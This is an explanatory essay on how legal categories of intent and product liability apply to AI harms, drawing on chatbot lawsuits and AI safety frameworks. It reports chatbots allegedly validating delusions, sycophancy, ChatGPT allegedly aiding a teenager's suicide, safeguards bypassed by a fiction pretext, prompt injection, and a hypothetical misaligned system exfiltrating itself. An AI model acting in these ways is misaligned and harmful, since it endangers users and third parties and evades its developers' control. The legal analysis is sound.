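# How the law's categories of intent would sort AI harms between misuse and malfunction

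## What do misuse and malfunction mean, and which states of mind does the law recognise?

Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) usually attribute the harm that an AI system helps to cause to either misuse or malfunction. Misuse means that somebody used the system for a wrongful or forbidden purpose, and malfunction means that the system behaved in a way that neither its developer nor its user wanted. The law's categories are much older and depend largely on whether the people involved meant the harm, foresaw it or failed to take care. Courts use these legal categories to decide who pays or goes to prison. The two sets of categories fit together worst when a user with bad intentions and a malfunctioning model both contributed to the same injury.

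Such a case can involve several parties. The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers it to the public in a product. One firm often does both. The user gives the system its instructions. The injured person may be the user or a third party who was not using the system.

### Where the two words come from

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main international survey of AI risks. It sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones a relative's voice to get money. Malfunctions are failures and unexpected harmful behaviour, such as made-up citations in a legal brief or bad medical advice. Systemic risks, such as large job losses, come from the spread of the technology across society,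 and they rarely leave one injured person with somebody to sue.

Bengio and colleagues warn that the categories overlap, and their own chapter contains two examples. Chatbots that companies have tuned to keep users engaged can reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous acts. Nobody intends that, yet they discuss it under malicious use, alongside other kinds of manipulation. They explain prompt injection in the section on malfunctions, even though it is a deliberate attack. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) that processes the page then works against its own user.

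Their definition of reliability, that a system functions as "the developer or user" intends, has a similar problem when the two want different things. For example, a chatbot that helps with a burglary is doing what the user intends but also what the developer has tried to prevent.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, classifies harms by intent and knowledge, which is closer to how a lawyer thinks. It defines misuse as a user's intentional use of a system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. If the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, the paper calls this misalignment. If the system causes such harm unknowingly, it is a mistake. The paper's example is an AI system that failed to recognise sarcasm and seriously recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza. Malfunction,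 as defined above, covers both misalignment and mistakes. The paper's fourth category, structural risks, covers harms in which no single person or system is at fault.

Shah and colleagues sort dangers this way to group those that call for similar defences: monitoring and access limits against hostile users, and better training and oversight against misaligned models. They state that the result is not a categorisation and that many real scenarios will be mixtures, such as a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers. Such mixtures are harder for a judge to deal with than for an engineer, who can apply both sets of defences.

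That paper uses "knowing" broadly. A system counts as knowing if it could in principle predict the reason for the harmful output, which means the reason must lie in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the reason into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small detector of patterns in the model's internal activity, to find it. On this definition sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is misalignment; Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's assessment of an argument agreed with the user's stated view 80% of the time. A joke about death that reaches a user at a funeral is a mistake rather than misalignment if nobody had told the system about the funeral.

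### The ladder of mental states

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that a crime requires. American lawyers mostly describe it with four terms from the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and professors, published the code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, and many adapted it. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, for example, follows it closely but replaces "purposely" with "intentionally". Justice Elena Kagan's plurality opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021) lists the four states from most to least blameworthy as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. According to the institute's summary in the ALI Adviser, *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, she ranked the last two lower because they involve too little concern about a risk of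 injury.

A person acts purposely towards a result when it is his "conscious object" to cause it, as when a driver sees a man he hates on a bicycle and steers into him. A person acts knowingly when he is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not he wants it. A driver who is late for a flight and accelerates through a crowd does not want to hit the people in the road, but he knows that he will hit some of them.

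Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend, aware that a car may be coming, is reckless even if he hopes the road is clear. Negligence means failing to notice such a risk when one should have. A driver who looks down to read a text message and never thinks about the crossing ahead is negligent. If he does think about the crossing and reads on, he is reckless. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, uses texting at the wheel to explain that the reasonable person is not the average person, since the average driver may text occasionally but a reasonable driver does not.

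Strict liability requires neither intent nor carelessness. In *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, Shrestha gives the example of a car that crashes because its steering wheel jams. The manufacturer is liable for the defect even if it took all due care. Criminal law uses strict liability much less. The *Model Penal Code*, which calls it absolute liability, allows it only for minor offences and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended to impose it.

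Proof of a higher mental state satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so the driver who aimed at the cyclist can still be convicted of reckless injury. If a criminal statute names no mental state, the prosecutor must show at least recklessness. A person who is aware of a high probability that some fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not. A mistake about the facts is a defence when it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. For example, someone who takes another person's umbrella, believing it to be his own, has not knowingly taken another person's property.

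### Whose mind, in which kind of case

Criminal law is one of four bodies of law that can apply when an AI system contributes to an injury. The other three belong to tort law, under which an injured person can claim money from whoever is legally responsible.

Under strict product liability, the injured person must show that the product was flawed but need not prove anyone's state of mind. Negligence depends on whether the defendant, whether a user or a firm, took the care that a reasonable person would have taken, regardless of what the defendant was thinking. Intentional tort requires that the defendant meant to cause the harmful result or knew that it was practically certain. Criminal liability depends on whether the accused had the state of mind that the offence requires.

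Product liability takes some account of foresight. Shrestha distinguishes manufacturing defects (faults in individual items) from design defects (flaws in the plan for the whole product line) and failures to warn. The usual tests for design defects and failures to warn refer to foreseeable risks, so a jury has to consider what the maker could have expected, though it need not find out what anyone at the firm had in mind.

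Negligence in tort also differs from criminal negligence. The *Model Penal Code* requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, while an ordinary civil suit requires only a lapse. Rane illustrates the civil standard with *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837. A man built a haystack at the edge of his land, and when his neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, he replied that he would chance it. After the stack burned, he argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a prudent man.

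Honest belief matters much more when the wrong depends on intent. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, give the example of fraud: a person who says something false while honestly believing it has not committed fraud. They add that generative AI is awkward because it can cause the same kinds of harm as human wrongdoers even when no human intends it. For example, a language model can produce a false and damaging claim about a real person that would be defamation if a human had made it.

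### Why the two vocabularies do not match

A court makes separate findings of purpose, recklessness or negligence for each defendant, whereas misuse and malfunction are labels for the whole incident. For example, a user may have wanted an injury that the developer carelessly made easier. That incident can be both misuse and malfunction, and neither label removes the need to assess the user and the developer separately.

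The two vocabularies also treat the developer differently. Shah and colleagues measure both misuse and misalignment against what the developer intended. In court, the developer is another defendant whose knowledge and care are in dispute. Suppose a firm learns that its chatbot feeds some users' delusions and keeps selling it unchanged. This is still a malfunction in the safety sense, because the firm never wanted the delusions. A court would be far more interested in what the firm knew and when it knew it.

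In the DeepMind paper, a user's act counts as misuse only if the user intends harm. A user who asks a chatbot for a strong rat poison, and does not care that children play where he will spread it, is reckless in the law's terms but has no obvious place in the paper's safety scheme. In product liability cases, "misuse" is a broader term and can cover an innocent use for which the maker did not design the product, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb.

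Lawyers and AI researchers also use some of the same words differently. At the workshop that Cooper and colleagues describe, legal scholars took "pre-training", the long first phase of training a model, to mean the preparation of data beforehand, and many technologists did not realise that "harm" has a specific meaning in law. "Know" is probably more misleading. Shah and colleagues count as knowledge even tendencies that a system cannot report, which they compare to a person's unconscious biases. Under the *Model Penal Code*, however, a person who acts on a bias without being aware of it has not acted knowingly. A safety researcher's statement that a model "knowingly" misled a user therefore does not imply mens rea.

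How these states of mind apply to the model itself is unsettled. The Code's definition of a person includes corporations where relevant but does not mention machines, and how to define intent for a model is a separate, difficult question.

### The neighbour case

An invented example with three versions combines these difficulties. A man talks with a chatbot for weeks and then injures the woman next door. She has never used the chatbot, so she is a third party.

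In version 1, the man falsely believes that his neighbour is poisoning him. He describes a metallic taste in his tap water and asks whether he is imagining things. The model's replies treat his suspicion as sound and point to a pattern in the dates when he felt ill. He never asks how to hurt anyone. His belief grows stronger as the replies continue, and he attacks his neighbour.

In version 2, he wants to hurt her from the start and expects the chatbot to refuse a plain request. So he falsely claims to be writing a crime novel and asks how one character could injure another. The chatbot answers, and he does what the answer describes.

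In version 3, he has a grudge over a fence and talks vaguely about getting even, but he has no plan. The model repeatedly takes his side, then gives him a plan to hurt her that he did not ask for. He adopts the plan and carries it out.

Version 1 is a malfunction, because neither the developer nor the man wanted a machine that confirms delusions. Version 2 is misuse, because the user wanted the answer the model gave and the developer did not. Version 3 has elements of both, because the ill will came from the man and the model supplied a plan he had not asked for. It is difficult to classify because he arguably wanted the plan once he saw it. In every version he means to hurt her at the moment of the injury, but the versions differ in how he formed that intent and in what the model contributed.

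### What a complaint, a motion to dismiss and a verdict establish

Most of the real AI cases have got no further than the first two stages of a lawsuit, so it matters what each stage can show. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that a civil suit begins when the injured person, the plaintiff, files a complaint with the court and serves a copy on the defendant. The complaint sets out the plaintiff's version of events and the legal claims based on it. It establishes only what the plaintiff alleges, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which parts of any chat log to quote.

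The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss. One ground is that the complaint "fails to state a claim that the law will recognize as enforceable" (U.S. Courts). To decide a motion on this ground, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. If the judge denies the motion, the claim goes forward, but the court has not yet found that the defendant did what the plaintiff alleges. If the judge grants it, the plaintiff loses before any evidence is tested, because even the plaintiff's own account would not support the claim.

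A case that survives moves on to discovery, in which the parties obtain evidence from each other. A party may then ask for summary judgment, which, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, lets the judge decide the case without a trial if the material facts are not in dispute. Otherwise the case goes to trial, usually before a jury, and the verdict is the first finding about what happened. The standard of proof depends on the kind of case. Nicolet College's *Going to Court* explains that civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the evidence need only slightly favour one side, while criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The same chat log might therefore be enough to hold a man liable to his neighbour but not enough to convict him. A jury's verdict does not bind other courts in later cases, and a settlement, in which the parties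 agree to end the suit, usually leaves no finding.

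## When does a user's misuse defeat a claim that an AI product was defective?

A user's misuse rarely defeats a product liability claim outright. Under California's standard jury instruction, the manufacturer has a complete defence only if it proves that the misuse was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse may still reduce the award, and it also affects whether the product counts as defective. In the chatbot cases, however, most of the argument so far has been about whether a chatbot is a product and whether the law allows anyone to sue over what it writes.

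### Is a chatbot a product?

The fullest American ruling on this question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people chat with bots that imitate fictional characters, celebrities and professionals. Sewell Setzer III downloaded it in April 2023, at 14, and spent most of his time there with characters from *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after a last exchange with that character about coming home to her. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier built a similar model.

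The defendants moved to dismiss, but the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of the suit continue (*Order*, 2025). At that early stage, Judge Anne Conway made no finding about what the app did to Sewell.

The company argued that it provided a service, to which strict liability does not apply. It could also rely on a long line of cases in which courts refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. Families had lost suits over *Dungeons & Dragons* booklets and violent video games because the alleged harm came from the content. But in 2022 a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product. The plaintiff said the app had distracted the driver who hit him, so his complaint was about how the app worked rather than any idea in it.

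Garcia objected both to the app's content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and to its design. She complained that the app did not check ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She added that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

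That last step is generous to plaintiffs. Every answer a chatbot gives depends on how the chatbot was designed, so another judge could use the same reasoning to bring almost any harmful answer within product liability. A stricter judge could apply the limit literally and reject any claim in which the words themselves caused the harm. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and needed liver transplants, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. The same court suggested in passing that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be different, and a language model that gives bad advice about mushrooms resembles both the book and that kind of software.

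Conway allowed the claims for strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and wrongful death. She also allowed a claim that the company was negligent because it had broken a Florida statute on sexual conduct towards children online. Google had to answer claims that it had supplied a component of a defective product and knowingly assisted the company's wrong. The only claim she dismissed for good was intentional infliction of emotional distress, because nothing alleged was outrageous enough under Florida law and the conduct was directed at Sewell rather than at his mother. She also dropped Google's parent, Alphabet, at Garcia's request, and made the founders wait 90 days before they could renew their objection to being sued in Florida.

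The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may find it persuasive, but it does not bind them. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman warned that interim wins like this may turn out to be "false hope". Morrison Foerster, in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, expected plaintiffs' lawyers to keep making similar arguments. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would settle the matter by classifying AI systems as products.

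### The speech defence and Section 230

The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She reasoned that the Constitution protects video games and social media feeds because they are expressive, and that the company had compared its output to them without explaining why words that a language model strings together are expressive too.

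She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). If a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that support some position, the algorithm carries out a person's choice about which messages to exclude. If the platform instead uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts, and the tool determines what counts as hateful, it is less clear that any person has chosen a message.

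This postpones the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free-speech group FIRE called the judge's analysis "cursory" and argued that the First Amendment had barred similar suits against other media for decades. FIRE has a point about the older cases, although none of them involved a medium that composes a new reply to each person. The same dispute is under way in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

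Even if chatbot output is speech, some claims could survive, and intent would matter again. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The publisher conceded, for purposes of the motion, that it had intended criminals to use the book. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. A chatbot developer would rarely concede that intent, and a plaintiff would struggle to prove it.

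Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is a separate defense. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so a person defamed in a Facebook post can usually sue the poster but not Facebook. It fits chatbots poorly because the model generates the answer, and under the statute anyone even partly responsible for creating information counts as a provider of it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion during a Supreme Court argument in 2023.

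Conway's order in *Garcia* does not discuss Section 230. A developer would have some trouble combining a Section 230 defence with the speech defence, because the more firmly it calls an answer its own expression, the harder it is to describe that answer as somebody else's information. Character Technologies avoided this problem by invoking the rights of its listeners. Section 230 might work better as a defence where one user writes a character's personality and another user talks to it.

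### Which kind of defect is a harmful answer?

A harmful answer is hard to classify as a manufacturing defect, like a crack in one bottle out of a million, even if it is a single bad reply among millions and the developer's own rules forbid it. Every customer uses the same model, so every copy has the tendency to produce that reply in those circumstances, and there is no sound copy to compare it with. The developer's written rules also describe behaviour that it hopes training will produce, and the model is not built from them the way a car is built from drawings.

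Plaintiffs therefore usually argue that the design was defective. California has used two tests since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a plaintiff can win on either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how serious the danger was, how likely it was to cause injury, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and how it would have made the product worse for users. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

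The California Supreme Court later limited the first test to products about which ordinary people have expectations from everyday experience. People expect a chatbot not to encourage a child's suicide. They probably have no settled expectation about how well it should detect that an adult is lying about his reasons for asking, so a judge might apply the risk-utility test to that case, with testimony from many expert witnesses.

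The third kind of defect is a failure to warn about dangers the maker knew or could have known about. The injured person's own knowledge matters here because a warning cannot help someone who already understands the danger. Conway noted in *Garcia* that failing to read a warning label also breaks the causal link, but she did not require Garcia to show a habit of heeding warnings.

Foreseeable misuse matters differently under each of these tests. It hardly affects whether a product has a manufacturing defect, since a bottle made with a crack is defective however it is used, though extreme misuse may mean that the crack did not cause the injury. Under the consumer-expectations test, it determines the range of uses for which the product must be reasonably safe. Under the risk-utility test, injuries from foreseeable misuse count among the design's risks. A maker may also have to warn against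 foreseeable misuse.

Courts have expected makers to foresee a fairly wide range of misuse. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a driver who had been drinking took a Mercury Cougar above 100 miles an hour on tyres that were not safe at that speed, and a tread separated. A federal appeals court upheld liability against Ford because buyers of such a fast car were likely to drive it fast. Even an assault does not necessarily end the maker's responsibility. In *Price v. Blaine Kern Artista* (1995), somebody pushed a casino entertainer from behind while he was wearing an oversized George Bush mask, and he blamed his injuries on the mask's lack of a supporting harness. The Nevada Supreme Court left it to a jury to decide whether the maker should have foreseen that someone might push a person wearing a caricature of a politician.

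Both cases involved a physical weakness that made an accident or an assault worse. A plan for violence is a harder case, because the information may be just as useful to an attacker as to a novelist or a police instructor. A plaintiff claiming defective design then has to identify a change that would have stopped the attacker without placing an unacceptable burden on everyone else.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

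The best-known attempt to defend a chatbot by arguing misuse is OpenAI's response to the parents of Adam Raine. Adam, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025, makes seven claims: strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn, negligence on the same two grounds, unfair business practices, wrongful death, and a survival action, which seeks compensation for what Adam suffered before he died.

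The parents allege that Adam went from discussing homework with ChatGPT to discussing his anxieties, and that by early 2025 it was giving him information about suicide methods. They allege that it discouraged him from leaving a sign for his family to find and later offered to draft a suicide note. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

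The October amendment added a history of OpenAI's rules for its models. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the company replaced them with its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. The new rules instructed the model to give distressed users space to feel heard, to offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI revised the rules again, leaving self-harm off the list of disallowed content and placing it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations. The parents allege that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

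Ostrovsky (2025), writing for TIME, reported that the family's lawyers saw the amendment as a move from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. But most of what they plead is still recklessness. They allege that OpenAI deliberately changed the rule with "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users. They do not allege that anyone there wanted Adam to die. Strict liability requires neither recklessness nor intent, so the allegation matters mainly because California allows punitive damages for conscious disregard proved by clear and convincing evidence.

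The history can also be read more favorably to OpenAI. The February 2025 rules, as quoted in the complaint, still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, and a company could reasonably worry that a flat refusal would leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. The parents reply that the instructions contradicted each other and that OpenAI kept firm refusals for copyright violations. They also cite a group of clinicians who in September 2025 urged the company to have ChatGPT state at once that it is not human and refer suicidal users to people who can help. That proposal suggests a design between a bare refusal and an open-ended conversation, the sort of alternative a jury would weigh under the risk-utility test.

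In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Its lawyers also raised a misuse defence, arguing that to the extent anything could count as a "cause", the harm resulted from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*.

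Lawyers commonly plead every available defence at this stage to avoid losing any, and the five phrases would have different legal effects. "Unforeseeable" use could defeat the claim if it were also the sole cause of the harm. "Unauthorized" use only means that Adam broke the company's rules. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes a fuller statement, in which the family's side added that OpenAI had no explanation for Adam's last hours.

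Edelson's reply helps to defeat the misuse defence, but it is in slight tension with another part of the case. The parents allege that ChatGPT did what OpenAI designed it to do, and that the death was not a "glitch". They also rely on OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations, and argue that consumers expect safety features to keep working. The law of design defects covers both a bad plan and a safeguard that failed, so the parents can make both arguments.

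There seems to be no ruling yet on OpenAI's misuse defence, and no verdict in *Raine*. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The suits came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, and OpenAI said the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. In November 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to San Francisco* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

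Rulings elsewhere have not settled it either. The closest case on the facts concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. A federal suit on behalf of Soelberg's estate is going ahead, as The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A separate suit on behalf of his mother's estate joined the coordinated cases in San Francisco. The two estates are in very different positions if OpenAI pleads misuse, because Soelberg did the killing and his mother was a third party. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed further suits against OpenAI in a single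 week in October 2026.

### Can a contract term make a use unforeseeable?

OpenAI's defence relies partly on its contract with users. Its *Terms of Use* (2024), in force when Adam died, stated that anyone who used the service agreed to them. According to press reports of the court filing, the company believed he had broken three rules: users under 18 needed a parent's permission, nobody was to use ChatGPT for self-harm, and nobody was to bypass its safety measures.

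These terms do not show that the use was unforeseeable. A company has usually thought of what it forbids, so a ban on self-harm is fairly good evidence that OpenAI expected some users to bring it up. The Model Spec contained instructions for how ChatGPT should reply when they did. The parents also quote a September 2025 interview in which Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and gone on to die. The age rule has a similar weakness, because a maker can foresee that some teenagers will not ask their parents for permission, particularly if it promotes the product to students.

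OpenAI's strongest point is its rule against bypassing safeguards. Someone who works hard to get round a safeguard has used the product in a way its maker tried to prevent, and in an extreme case the effort might count as highly extraordinary. Adam's case does not look extreme. The *New York Times* reported in August 2025 that he had sometimes told ChatGPT his questions were for a story, and that ChatGPT had given him the idea. Such a simple pretence is also among the first any developer would expect.

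Terms of use can affect a lawsuit in other ways. A clear, prominent rule may serve as a warning, and a user who ignores it may bear a share of the blame. A clause may require arbitration instead of a trial, or cap what the company owes. But American courts generally do not let the seller of a new product use a disclaimer to escape liability for physical injury. Minors can often cancel their contracts, as Garcia did on Sewell's behalf, and a contract does not bind a third party who never agreed to it.

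The wording in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) that forbids the promotion or facilitation of suicide took effect in late October 2025, more than six months after Adam's death. OpenAI would therefore have to rely on its earlier policies and show that they covered a boy who was talking about himself.

### Does a safety measure become a promise?

Developers reasonably worry that this reasoning would make a careful firm easier to sue than a careless one. Many of them state publicly that they train their models to avoid whatever their usage policies forbid. If a court treats each such statement as part of the product's intended design, then any forbidden answer departs from that design, and a user who tricks the model into giving one has revealed a malfunction. A rival that promised nothing and trained its model to answer everything could reply that its product worked as intended.

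*Raine* supports the worry to some extent. The parents' best evidence that a safer design was feasible is OpenAI's former refusal rule, and their next best is its refusals over copyright. They also argue that consumers expected more of ChatGPT because OpenAI marketed it as having built-in safeguards. In strict liability cases, California lets plaintiffs cite improvements a maker introduced after the injury as evidence of a defect, though federal courts generally do not. OpenAI announced parental controls after the family sued.

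But the argument is weaker than it first appears, because the design tests cover more than the maker's own promises. Under the risk-utility test, the rival that omitted an inexpensive and effective safeguard faces a serious risk of liability whatever it intended. A safeguard also prevents injuries that would otherwise lead to lawsuits. Suppose a chatbot would contribute to 100 injuries without a safeguard, and a safeguard prevents 95 of them. If every case is worth the same amount, the promise makes the firm worse off only if fewer than five of the original 100 plaintiffs would have won, even if all five remaining plaintiffs win. If the safeguard prevents only half the injuries, the firm is worse off if the promise more than doubles each plaintiff's chance of winning.

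The penalty is therefore most likely to fall on companies that heavily advertise weak safeguards. That may be good for consumers, who might otherwise rely on those safeguards. But it also discourages candour, since a firm can keep a safeguard and stop describing it. Courts could reduce that problem by treating a firm's published rules as evidence of what was feasible and asking separately whether the safeguard was reasonably good, rather than treating each failure as a defect in itself.

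### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new *Product Liability Directive* (2024/2853) answers some of these questions for products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products, but a product that its maker substantially modifies, even through a software update, can count as new.

The directive defines software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems by name. It doesn't cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of a business. Compensable damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. But the preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product, so European courts may well draw Conway's distinction between an app and the ideas within it. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not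 a defective product even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Chatbot developers will presumably cite that case, while injured people will cite the new preamble's statement that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use". Under the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of attention or the predictable behaviour of children. That description easily covers a teenager who confides in a chatbot, but probably not a man who looks for a way to hurt someone. Deliberate crime may therefore defeat a European claim when the court decides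 whether the product was defective.

An injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume the defect if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances, much as an American jury may sometimes infer carelessness from a malfunction. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption. The preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. A chatbot that suddenly urges a calm user to attack somebody might also qualify, but a sycophantic answer is usually fluent and plausible, so a judge may not consider it an obvious malfunction. A separate rule, which may be more useful against AI developers, lets courts presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

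The directive is most distinctive where a defect and a person's conduct both contribute to the harm. If a third party contributed, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person, although it may try to recover part of the money from the third party under national law. If the injured person was at fault, a court may reduce the award or refuse it. Companies cannot limit or exclude their liability to the injured person by contract. Under these rules, OpenAI's misuse defence would have to rest on what Adam did and on whether the product was defective, and his breach of the terms would matter only as evidence of one or the other.

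### The neighbour case

The injured woman may have a claim even though she never used the chatbot. Florida, for example, extends strict liability to foreseeable bystanders, and the terms of use do not bind her. In version 1, she has a good design claim if the judge treats the chatbot's tendency to confirm delusions as a feature of the app rather than an idea within it. A frightened man who asks for reassurance is using a chatbot in a foreseeable way. Version 2 is her weakest case. Misuse alone should not defeat her claim, because the false story about a crime novel is a familiar trick and therefore foreseeable, but she would have to show that a safer design could have stopped this man without refusing honest novelists. In version 3, the man's grudge does not rebut the complaint that the model produced a plan for violence that he had not requested, and the developer could hardly call his conduct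 the sole cause. Under the new European directive, if she proved a defect in any version, the man's part in the attack would not reduce what the developer owed her.

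## When must a developer take care against a user's wrongdoing?

A developer must take reasonable care against a user's wrongdoing when its own conduct makes that wrongdoing foreseeably more likely or more harmful, unless a judge rules that it owes no duty in that type of case. Judges have made this exception for many sellers of ordinary goods. OpenAI is asking for a similar exception in the suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and the court does not seem to have ruled yet. Negligence law covers services as well as products, so these suits could continue even if the court decides that a chatbot is not a product.

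### Duty, breach, causation and harm

An injured person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. The judge decides whether there was a duty, and the jury normally decides the rest. If the judge finds that the developer owed no duty, the case can end before the plaintiff sees any of the developer's internal records.

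People generally have a duty not to physically injure others through their own carelessness. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a man's trenching machine struck a buried electric cable in an area he said a company employee had marked as safe. The Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk", even if nobody could have foreseen the particular accident. Rinkerman (2026) notes in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* that Judge Conway found a duty sufficient to support the negligence claim in *Garcia*. But the person injured in that case was the user, not a third party.

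To decide whether a defendant breached the duty, courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), omitting a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the injury, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose that software to check whole conversations for signs of planned violence would cost a developer $2 million a year and prevent one $10 million injury every two years. P × L is then $5 million a year, so leaving the software out is careless. If it would also cut off novelists and police instructors, costing them $4 million a year, the total burden is $6 million a year and leaving it out is reasonable. Juries rarely get such exact numbers, but much of the argument about chatbots is about the cost to legitimate users like these.

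Causation usually means that the injury would not have happened without the breach. California courts instead ask whether the breach was a "substantial factor" in the injury, a slightly different test. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects causation to decide the negligence claims against OpenAI and the results to depend heavily on the facts of each case.

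### When does another person's crime count against the defendant?

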